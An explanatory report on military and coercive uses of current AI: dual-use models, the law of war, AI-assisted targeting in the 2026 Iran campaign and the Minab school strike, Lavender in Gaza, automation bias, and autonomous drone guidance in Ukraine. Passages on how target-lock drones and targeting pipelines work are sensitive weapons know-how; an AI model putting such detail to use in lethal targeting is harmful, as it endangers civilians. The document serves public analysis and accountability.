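# Military and geopolitical misuse of current AI, and whether it can be managed before artificial general intelligence

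## What counts as military or coercive misuse of today's AI?

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces, both in weapons and in planning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that states have mandated to protect people affected by armed conflict, works on the law that governs it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI includes under the term autonomous weapons, decision-support software, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Governments also use the same techniques off the battlefield, for instance to sway voters abroad or to track their own citizens' movements. Much of this is legal, and some is routine, such as software that predicts when a truck will need a new gearbox. Misuse is the narrower category of deliberate uses that break the law of war or other international law, or that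 coerce a state or population by illegitimate means.

Existing systems are enough for all of these uses, but many developers are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks and can act with some independence. Definitions differ on whether the system must match an average adult or the best specialists, and on whether to count only work at a computer, include physical tasks or look at economic value. The expected arrival date depends on the definition, and forecasters disagree even when they share one. The years until AGI arrives are the pre-AGI period. The central question is whether states and companies can bring military and coercive misuse under control within that period, and any answer depends first on what the techniques do and what the law allows.

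### The techniques, and why they are hard to fence off

Five kinds of technology matter most. Image recognition finds and names objects in photographs and video. Sensor fusion merges readings from cameras, radar, radio receivers and other instruments into one estimate of what is where. Navigation and control software steers a vehicle and keeps it on course. A large language model, trained on very large amounts of text, produces text, code or actions in response to instructions. A software agent pursues a goal over many steps, usually using a language model to choose each step and call other programs to carry it out.

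Armed forces already deploy products that use these techniques. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 systems from nine countries, including drones, robotic ground vehicles, ships and command software, and marks 14 as deployed, based on public data from 2019 to 2024. The list includes any system with documented "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", so inclusion does not prove that AI picks the targets.

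Much of the underlying software is dual use, meaning that it can serve civilian and military purposes with little or no change. Suppose a mapping company has a vision model that finds cars in satellite images. In training, the model has learned to detect edges and shadows, and then vehicle-sized shapes against a road or a field. An engineer who wants to find missile launchers instead can keep nearly all of that learning and train the model a little further on images with the launchers labeled, using the same code and computers.

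Missiles are far easier to control than AI models. Each one needs its own propellant, casing and guidance unit and has to be built in a factory, so inspectors can look for the factory and count what leaves it. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy in minutes and send abroad over an ordinary connection. The copy on a map-maker's server looks the same as the copy in a military headquarters until somebody at the headquarters retrains theirs.

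Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small". They expect governments to react by restricting what researchers publish and where they travel. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the political scientist Denise Garcia (2026) names face recognition, language processing and predictive analysis as civilian capabilities that armies can adapt easily, and observes that private companies create most military AI. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, asks the United Nations in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* to treat dual use as one of the three most pressing problems.

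The argument has limits, though, because labeled pictures of launchers are much scarcer than labeled pictures of cars. A model may also fail where the ground looks different. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An army that wants a reliable weapon therefore has to do more than relabel. It also needs chips, airframes and warheads, which are physical goods, and governments already control exports of AI hardware. Dual use therefore undermines controls on models more than controls on finished weapons.

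### Software that recommends, weapons that select

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person who formally decides. The software does not fire weapons itself. According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, these systems draw on satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds or mobile phone signals to produce analyses, recommendations or predictions.

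An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes the process. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signature. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, one type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user knows what sort of thing the weapon should hit but cannot know in advance which object it will hit, or exactly where and when.

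A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The ICRC treats the landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, and it also counts certain ship-defence guns that fire on incoming missiles as autonomous. Many drones fall outside its definition. Anews, in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), points out that the operator of a remotely controlled drone may make every decision about targets and force. The ICRC's definition also excludes drones that only navigate by themselves, or that lock on to a target a person has already chosen.

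Other definitions draw the boundary in nearly the same place. The US Department of Defense classifies weapons by the operator's role (Congressional Research Service, 2026). With a human "in the loop", a person selects the targets and the weapon engages only those. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects targets while a person monitors it and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon needs no further human intervention, and only this last class meets the American definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Critics cited by Simmons-Edler and colleagues find the definition that the United States has submitted to the UN too broad, since it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead classify systems by their behaviour, with special oversight for any system that cannot function without machine learning and that contributes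 to decisions on lethal force, even if it only gives advice. Their category therefore includes both weapons and decision-support systems, which are usually treated separately.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, recorded provisional consensus on defining such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A June 2026 draft kept the three verbs. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published at the US military academy at West Point, describes selection as the core of the definition.

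Agreeing on what a weapon does doesn't settle what a person must do when it is used. Human control is the requirement that a person understand, limit and be able to stop a use of force. Humanitarian campaigners demand "meaningful human control". American doctrine calls for "appropriate human judgment", a standard that relies on testing, training and robust design and does not require direct control over each use of force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find both standards hard to apply because nobody has set measurable criteria for "meaningful" or a metric for sufficient "judgment". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations disagreed sharply when several states pressed in Geneva in March 2026 for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

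A system's formal category also doesn't show how much judgement a person exercised in the field. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, may switch during a mission between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that its software carries out. A decision-support system formally keeps a person in the loop, but people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the ICRC says stress and pressure make it worse. The ICRC calls an officer who launches an attack on the software's output alone a "human rubber stamp".

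### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law, the law of war, binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use. Three of its rules are directly relevant to AI. They appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also considers them customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

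*Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter two. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection as soon as they surrender or wounds leave them defenceless. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Warships and military radars meet that test by their nature, while other objects meet it only through their use. The ICRC's example is a civilian vehicle, which is a lawful target for as long as an army uses it to carry soldiers to the front. An autonomous weapon set to hit such vehicles could easily strike similar ones full of fleeing civilians.

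Dual use complicates distinction further. The ICRC explains that a technology company's staff and buildings are civilian by default, but infrastructure that a warring party uses may become a military objective if it passes the same test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider it unclear how that doctrine applies to models, training data and computing power that serve both civilian and military customers.

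*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law sets no ratio. Expected harm includes indirect effects that the attacker can reasonably foresee, such as those of damage to a city's infrastructure. The test is what the attacker could know beforehand, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach. States disagree about how much of an operation to weigh at once. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several others weigh the advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for linked strikes, for example when loitering weapons target individual radars as part of an assault on one air-defence system, but wants unrelated strikes weighed separately.

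The rule of *precautions* requires an attacker to take constant care to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, given both military and humanitarian considerations. On the ICRC's reading, the rule may require a commander not to use an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would let a person intervene and so reduce the harm.

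All three rules require judgement about a particular target at a particular moment, but an autonomous weapon strikes some time after a person has made that judgement. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess, when activating the weapon, every strike it might make over its whole area and period of operation. That is manageable for a gun that covers empty sea for ten minutes and close to impossible for a drone that searches for people to attack in a city. This conclusion assumes that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and the ICRC concedes that views differ on this. If the attack began only when the weapon selected its target, no person would be making the assessment at the moment the law requires it.

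### Lawful use, contested use, misuse and accident

People in this debate often conflate four things that are distinct in law and common sense. One hypothetical army equipped with the launcher-finding model can illustrate all four.

In the first case, the model flags a launcher on an empty plain. An analyst checks fresh drone footage, an officer estimates that the blast will reach no civilians, and the commander orders the strike. This is lawful military use, and the software may have made it safer. The ICRC accepts that careful use of such systems can improve compliance with the law. Some states already use software to estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC suggests tools that would recognise civilians or protective emblems and alert troops to them.

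Use becomes contested when the same model flags two hundred objects in a morning and one officer approves each within a minute, based on a score and a thumbnail image. A person has authorised every strike, but lawyers will disagree over whether that authorisation is a decision or a formality. The American campaign against Iran raised the same issue. *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap*, an opinion piece in The Diplomatic Insight, grants that humans made the final call but asks whether a sign-off amounts to real control when an algorithm has processed 150 intelligence sources in seconds.

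Deliberate misuse doesn't require better technology. The commander could tell his operators to treat every vehicle leaving a besieged town as a launcher, although he knows that families are fleeing in them. A government can also misuse AI without firing a shot, by sending software agents into a neighbour's power grid and threatening a blackout unless the neighbour leaves an alliance. Different rules of international law apply to that threat. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states, and customary law forbids one state to coerce another in matters that are the other's to decide. The rule against shooting at refugees is much clearer than the point at which pressure becomes coercion, so findings of coercive misuse will more often be open to argument.

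An accident is a different case. The army moves to a new climate, where the model mistakes a water tanker for a launcher. The analyst follows the procedure and sees nothing wrong, and the strike kills the driver, which nobody intended. But a lack of intent isn't always an excuse. In the ICRC's view, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon without sufficiently understanding its effects in the circumstances commits an indiscriminate attack, "tantamount to blind firing". By the same logic, if the army knowingly skipped testing in the new climate, the strike is closer to misuse than a pure accident would be.

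States disagree on what counts as misuse. The ICRC, which is a party to the dispute because it is campaigning for a new treaty, acknowledges that states hold different views on which limits already follow from existing law. It holds that a weapon whose behaviour can change through machine learning after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and that attacks on people by autonomous weapons carry a significant risk of violations in almost any realistic battle. These are serious legal opinions, but they are not settled law. The defence officials whom Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe see autonomous weapons as an extension of ordinary automation and believe existing procedures can handle them. One state might therefore consider an autonomous attack on infantry in open country lawful, while another considers it misuse. However, international law already prohibits indiscriminate,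 biological and chemical weapons, whether or not they use AI.

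## How does AI help choose targets, and what has happened when armies relied on it?

The US military planned its 2026 air campaign against Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program in which a user can find an object, choose a weapon and order the strike. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir took over. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) places Maven in a long history of attempts to shorten the "kill chain", the soldiers' term for the sequence from finding a target to hitting it.

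### From sensor to strike

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives the fullest public description of the system. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its copy data from 179 sources, including drone video, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering such material and 3 percent analysing it. Merging the feeds saves that labour but doesn't update the data, so if a database still lists a barracks ten years after the soldiers moved out, the map will show it as a barracks.

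Image-recognition models then search the video and satellite pictures for vehicles, people and equipment, and put a yellow box around each candidate on the user's screen. An analyst is supposed to confirm or correct the label. Military Times cites 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. CSIS reports that the system has improved a great deal since 2024 but gives no new accuracy figures. A model's confidence scores can also be unreliable. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its scores implied 90 percent.

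The software uses the detections and existing databases to produce a prioritised list of proposed targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises a Washington Post report that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, with precise coordinates, and ranked them by importance. The Post's text on the link blog skybrian-links attributes the claim to two anonymous people familiar with the system. The ranking reflects whatever measure of military value someone has built into the software. A high rank does not show that the object is still military, but a reviewer may well be slower to question number 3 on the list than number 300.

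Once the user has picked a target, a recommendation algorithm compares the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to The Decoder's summary of the Guardian's reporting, it also compares stockpile levels and each weapon's past performance against similar targets. Neither list includes civilian harm, which the rule of precautions requires planners to consider when choosing a weapon. If the comparison contains no casualty estimate, a planner has to add one by hand after the software has already recommended a weapon.

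Military lawyers traditionally advise commanders on the legal consequences of a strike. The Guardian reported that Palantir's system now uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds, and Military Times writes that the software drafts a justification for each strike. A language model can do this only from the facts in the file. If the file describes a naval barracks, the draft will explain why a naval barracks is a lawful target, and the reasoning may be sound even if the description is wrong. The lawyer's most useful contribution is to ask whether the facts are true, but a finished draft makes it tempting to check the wording instead. Proportionality is even harder for a program to assess, because the law gives no ratio to calculate.

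The last step is approval, in which an officer either authorises the strike or passes the package up for a further decision, according to Vision of Humanity, a research website on peace and conflict. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. The officer can in principle catch any of the earlier mistakes, but only by checking the evidence behind the recommendation, which takes time that the software is meant to save.

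Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's large language model, does inside Maven. Military Times reports that it ranks targets "semi-autonomously". Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps the other modules work together and doesn't itself recommend targets. Part of the argument for this reading is that Maven could already merge data and assess damage before large language models existed. According to CSIS, such models appear to add the ability to answer questions in ordinary language and to search for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official credits the models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Claude was certainly in the system, even while Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over the terms of its use, but there is much less evidence that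 it picked targets.

### A thousand targets in a day

The campaign, which Washington calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) put the total above 2,000 by 5 March. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), gives 13,000 after one month. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

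AI's contribution to this pace is less certain than the headlines suggest. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The 2003 planners had none of this software, so if Cooper's comparison is fair, a large staff could do about half as much without it. The evidence that AI saves labour is stronger. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In the passage that CSIS quotes, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff.

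Fewer people and more targets leave less time for each target. Outsiders don't know how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, but we can estimate a range for the time per target by assuming that one reviewer checks each target and that reviewers work around the clock without breaks. The table shows the results at three speeds: the pace of the first day, the same 1,000 targets spread over 48 hours, and 1,000 an hour. The last speed is a goal rather than a recorded pace, and comes from Probasco's report, which C4ISRNET, a defence news site, quotes on the ambition to help a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour".

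| Reviewers on duty at once | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 1,000 targets in 48 hours | 1,000 targets in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 58 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes | 6 minutes |

If two people have to check each target independently, every figure halves. Twenty-nine minutes is enough to compare an old satellite photograph with a new one and search the internet for the address, but seventy-two seconds is not. The opening day's pace therefore did not by itself rule out a real check, provided that Central Command had put a couple of dozen people on the task. Many of the targets also came from lists that analysts had compiled over years, so somebody could have spent more time on them. The figures in the right-hand column are worrying for targets that appear during the fighting, because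 those get no such preparation.

The United States gained less from speed than its leaders expected. Cooper told Washington in July that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, according to Axios's sources. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

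### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children. Other counts are higher, with Military Times citing UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead, the Arms Control Association reporting over 170, and Defense One reporting 175. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces carried out the strike, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its investigation.

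The school building had once belonged to an adjoining base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media. But Central Command used Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the building as part of the base. These facts are fairly clear, but there is a dispute over why nobody corrected the data and whether AI had anything to do with it.

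*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report from March, relies on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They describe the base as a deliberate target, which planners choose long in advance, probably from a list that Central Command has kept for decades. People compile such a list and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers check each entry again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this in this case. According to the report, the military uses AI mainly for unknown or moving targets, and AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake.

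The Los Angeles Times later reported a more specific failure, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the warning never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. The US Government Accountability Office had criticised the arrangement in 2020. American doctrine also makes "target vetting", a check on the underlying intelligence, optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

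The New York Times, which The Decoder also cites, reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up. Newer images would have helped, but the old ones probably already showed the change.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review that named overreliance on AI as one of several causes. O'Connor likewise lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. This fits poorly with the headline of the Semafor report, but better with its contents. Albergotti's sources and the Los Angeles Times explain how a school got into the target database, and overreliance would explain why planners trusted the entry. Defense One had similarly suggested in March that Maven let targeting run faster than people could validate the data. Until the Pentagon releases the review, outsiders can't tell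 whether "overreliance" means that officers took Maven's display at face value, that they skipped the vetting, or something else.

AI would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. A program that compares images might well have flagged the new wall and the separate entrance, and either an automated search or a person with a browser would have found the school's website. But the military had suitable image-comparison software and still hit the school, because the software helps only if somebody points it at the right building and acts on the result.

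Stale records are the cause best supported by public evidence, and AI's contribution is unproven. Nothing public suggests that commanders knew they were attacking a school, so the strike looks like an accident rather than misuse. But commanders had reason to know that the database was unreliable, because government auditors had said so six years earlier. If they went ahead at record speed without the optional check, the legal question is whether they did everything feasible to verify the target.

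### Somalia, Syria and Iraq before 2026

A single disaster can't show whether AI makes strikes more or less harmful on average. The closest thing to a statistical test comes from Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. Shabibi also wrote a companion article for The Intercept that month, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

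Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the extra deaths came from the extra strikes. Recorded deaths per strike rose from 0.39 before Maven's arrival to 0.52 afterwards. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The 0.52 figure matters for the precision claim because a tool that made strikes more accurate should have lowered the number of deaths per strike.

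The study can't establish that Maven caused either change. The Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" earlier in 2017, and had relaxed the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that lower-level officers could now authorise strikes. These looser rules alone could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike. There is no comparison group, such as a similar region with the looser rules but without Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible". The death counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that 91 to 167 civilians have been killed over the whole campaign since 2007, while the US military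 admits to five. The evidence does support Shabibi's weaker conclusion that the Somali record shows no sign of the promised reduction in harm.

Palantir's spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is "critical" to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen, but gave no figures on Somalia.

In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a man named Barakat, said that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software worked as intended by detecting the vehicle, but no detector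 could have shown why the men were there.

In February 2024 the United States bombed sites in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning helped identify the targets of those strikes, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, as Airwars records. When asked about the role of AI, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), and an army can't judge whether AI improved its strikes if it doesn't know which ones used it.

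### Lavender and Gospel

Israel used AI to choose targets in Gaza on a larger scale and, if the main published account is accurate, with much weaker checks. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* names two systems, Gospel and Lavender, that merge intelligence and recommend targets. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, while Lavender proposes people. Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine in April 2024.

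By their account, Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects. Early in the war, staff checked a sample by hand and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers also said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

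The Israeli army disputed this. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition. Part of this reply describes the army's rules, whereas the officers described what they did in practice. An analyst could follow the rule and still examine a target for only 20 seconds, but it would be hard to call that human control. Independent investigators have not had access to the logs that would settle the matter.

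If the officers reported it correctly, commanders rather than a program decided how many civilian deaths to tolerate. Lavender made it possible to apply that decision to tens of thousands of people, which is why the case is closer to deliberate misuse than Minab is. An army that attacks people at home based on a list, knowing that one name in ten is wrong, has accepted those errors in advance.

### Why people accept the recommendation

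Officers who approve a target in seconds may be obeying orders, running out of time, or showing automation bias, which psychologists were studying long before Maven. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants did worse at monitoring than the ones without the aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when it was contradicted by other instruments that they knew were fully reliable.

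Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a test closer to war with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore put army officers in the group that trusts AI too much.

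Neither experiment tested trained officers in combat, where mistakes can kill. Real stakes might make people more careful, but fatigue and pressure have the opposite effect. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that military systems make the problem worse by chaining several algorithms together, so one model's unexamined error becomes the next one's input.

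Language models add another difficulty, because a false claim in fluent prose looks much like a true one. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report that an American intelligence analysis relied on false claims from an AI model. A person wrote the analysis and other people presumably read it, but it still influenced a military operation.

### The argument from precision

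There is a serious argument that AI can spare civilians, and Minab supports part of it. Human analysts put a school on a target list there, and human reviewers left it on. Probasco's report, which C4ISRNET quotes, describes targeting without Maven as slow manual work in which people can make mistakes at every stage, from collecting the data to granting permission. A program could check every entry on a target list against current maps, business listings and satellite pictures in an afternoon, which the Defense Intelligence Agency failed to do in years. Some of the targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times want such a program. If AI lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, a commander could also assign some of the other 1,980 to checking targets.

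Commanders choose how to use the time AI saves, and so far they seem to have used it to act faster. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools, so they don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody checks, and AI that just copies existing procedures "can speed up that type of error".

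Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though each one draws attention. Regulators can compare human-driven and self-driving cars by dividing crashes by miles driven, but the public has no reliable count of the harm from air strikes and no record of which strikes used AI. The total number of civilian deaths also matters, as well as the rate per strike. If AI halved that rate while the army carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

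A proper test of how AI affects civilian harm would need a log for every strike. It would record which AI tools planners used and at which step, how old the intelligence was, how long each reviewer spent on the strike, what civilian harm was expected, and which rules of engagement applied. Independent investigators would then establish the actual harm, and analysts could compare the results of similar strikes under the same rules, with and without AI.

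An army could get part of the answer in peacetime by testing whether reviewers with software judge targets better than either does alone. It could take old target files, including some it now knows to be wrong, add deliberate errors such as a clinic labeled as a depot, and give them to three groups: reviewers alone, software alone, and reviewers with software. It would then compare the share of errors each group caught and the number of lawful targets each wrongly rejected. Repeating the trial with one minute per file instead of thirty would show how less time affects accuracy.

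The United States has been cutting the staff who could collect such evidence. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent in early 2026. He also reduced the team that assesses civilian casualties for Central Command from ten people to one. At the average pace of the campaign's first 38 days, that person would have had to assess about 340 targets a day.

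## How far do weapons now attack without a human decision?

Maven leaves the final decision to an officer. In Ukraine, many drones now routinely finish their attack after the pilot has lost contact. A much smaller number, most of them apparently experimental, select their own targets, although the same small computer can do both jobs.

### From remote control to a free search

Autonomy in weapons is a matter of degree, depending on how much a person settles before the software takes over.

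| Degree | What a person decides | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Route, target and moment of impact | Keeps the aircraft stable | An ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies through video goggles |
| Preset flight | Coordinates, before launch | Flies there and hits whatever is at that point | Iran's Shahed-136 |
| Guidance in the last stretch | The individual target, by marking it on the video | Follows the marked object and steers into it | Ukraine's Bumblebee quadcopter |
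| Choice at a chosen site | The site and the type of object | Picks an object near the site | Russia's Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia, by Ukrainian investigators' account |
| Search of an area | The area and the type of target | Finds and attacks a target whose position nobody knew | Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar signals |

Only the last two rows describe a weapon that selects its own target, and the fourth is borderline because a person has already picked the site.

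Guiding a drone onto a marked target is the simpler task, because the software doesn't need to recognise what the target is. The pilot draws a box around a truck, for example, on the video screen. The software stores the image inside the box, searches each new frame for the closest match and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre.

To select a target, the software needs a model trained to recognise a class of object, such as "truck" or "fuel tank". It must then scan the scene, find objects of that class and choose one. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such a system compares camera images with stored examples and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

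### Why jamming pushes the pilot out

An FPV drone pilot depends on two radio links, one for video and one for commands. A jammer can drown out either. Both links are also weakest in the last seconds before impact, when the drone drops low and hills or buildings block the signal, so pilots often lose control then.

The Vietnamese article *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* (VTC News) describes a typical case. Ukrainian crews wanted to hit a warehouse near the village of Borysivka where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. Jamming brought down two ordinary drones. A third crew sent a Bumblebee drone, checked the building against a digital map, locked onto the target and flipped a switch that handed control to the software. The drone lost all contact near the ground but still hit the building's outer wall. Nobody knows whether it injured any soldiers.

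Drones can also lose their link without being jammed. The Ukrainian analyst Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, says steep dives sometimes cut the Hornet strike drone's satellite connection. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian retelling of his interview with Business Insider, adds that some drones navigate by matching camera images to stored maps instead of using satellites. Both armies also use an alternative to autonomy, drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't block the cable and the pilot stays in control, but it adds weight and limits range.

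Target lock works only if the radio link survives until the pilot has seen the target. If jamming covers the whole approach, the drone can fly to preset coordinates, but this is useless against a vehicle that has moved. Alternatively, its software can look for a target on arrival. A drone without a radio also gives off no signal for defenders to detect, but nobody can call it back if the strike turns out to be unlawful.

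### What the battlefield evidence supports

The best-known performance figures come from the think tank CSIS. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports its finding that guidance in the last stretch of flight raises FPV drones' hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones per target are often enough instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since the hit rates imply an average of five to ten drones per hit without the guidance and fewer than 1.5 with it. But they come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and the manufacturers have a commercial interest in reporting high hit rates.

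In 2024, when Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in bulk, it procured 10,000 of them and produced about two million drones of all kinds, so the AI-enhanced share was about 0.5 percent. Ukraine will produce six to seven million small FPV attack drones in 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*, but the forecast does not include a figure for those with AI guidance. The Bumblebee's maker claimed more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. VTC News reports that drones under full human control still cause most of the casualties.

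Unmanned weapons are not necessarily autonomous. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in 2026 that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder points out that people steered the ground robots by hand in a comparable operation in December 2024.

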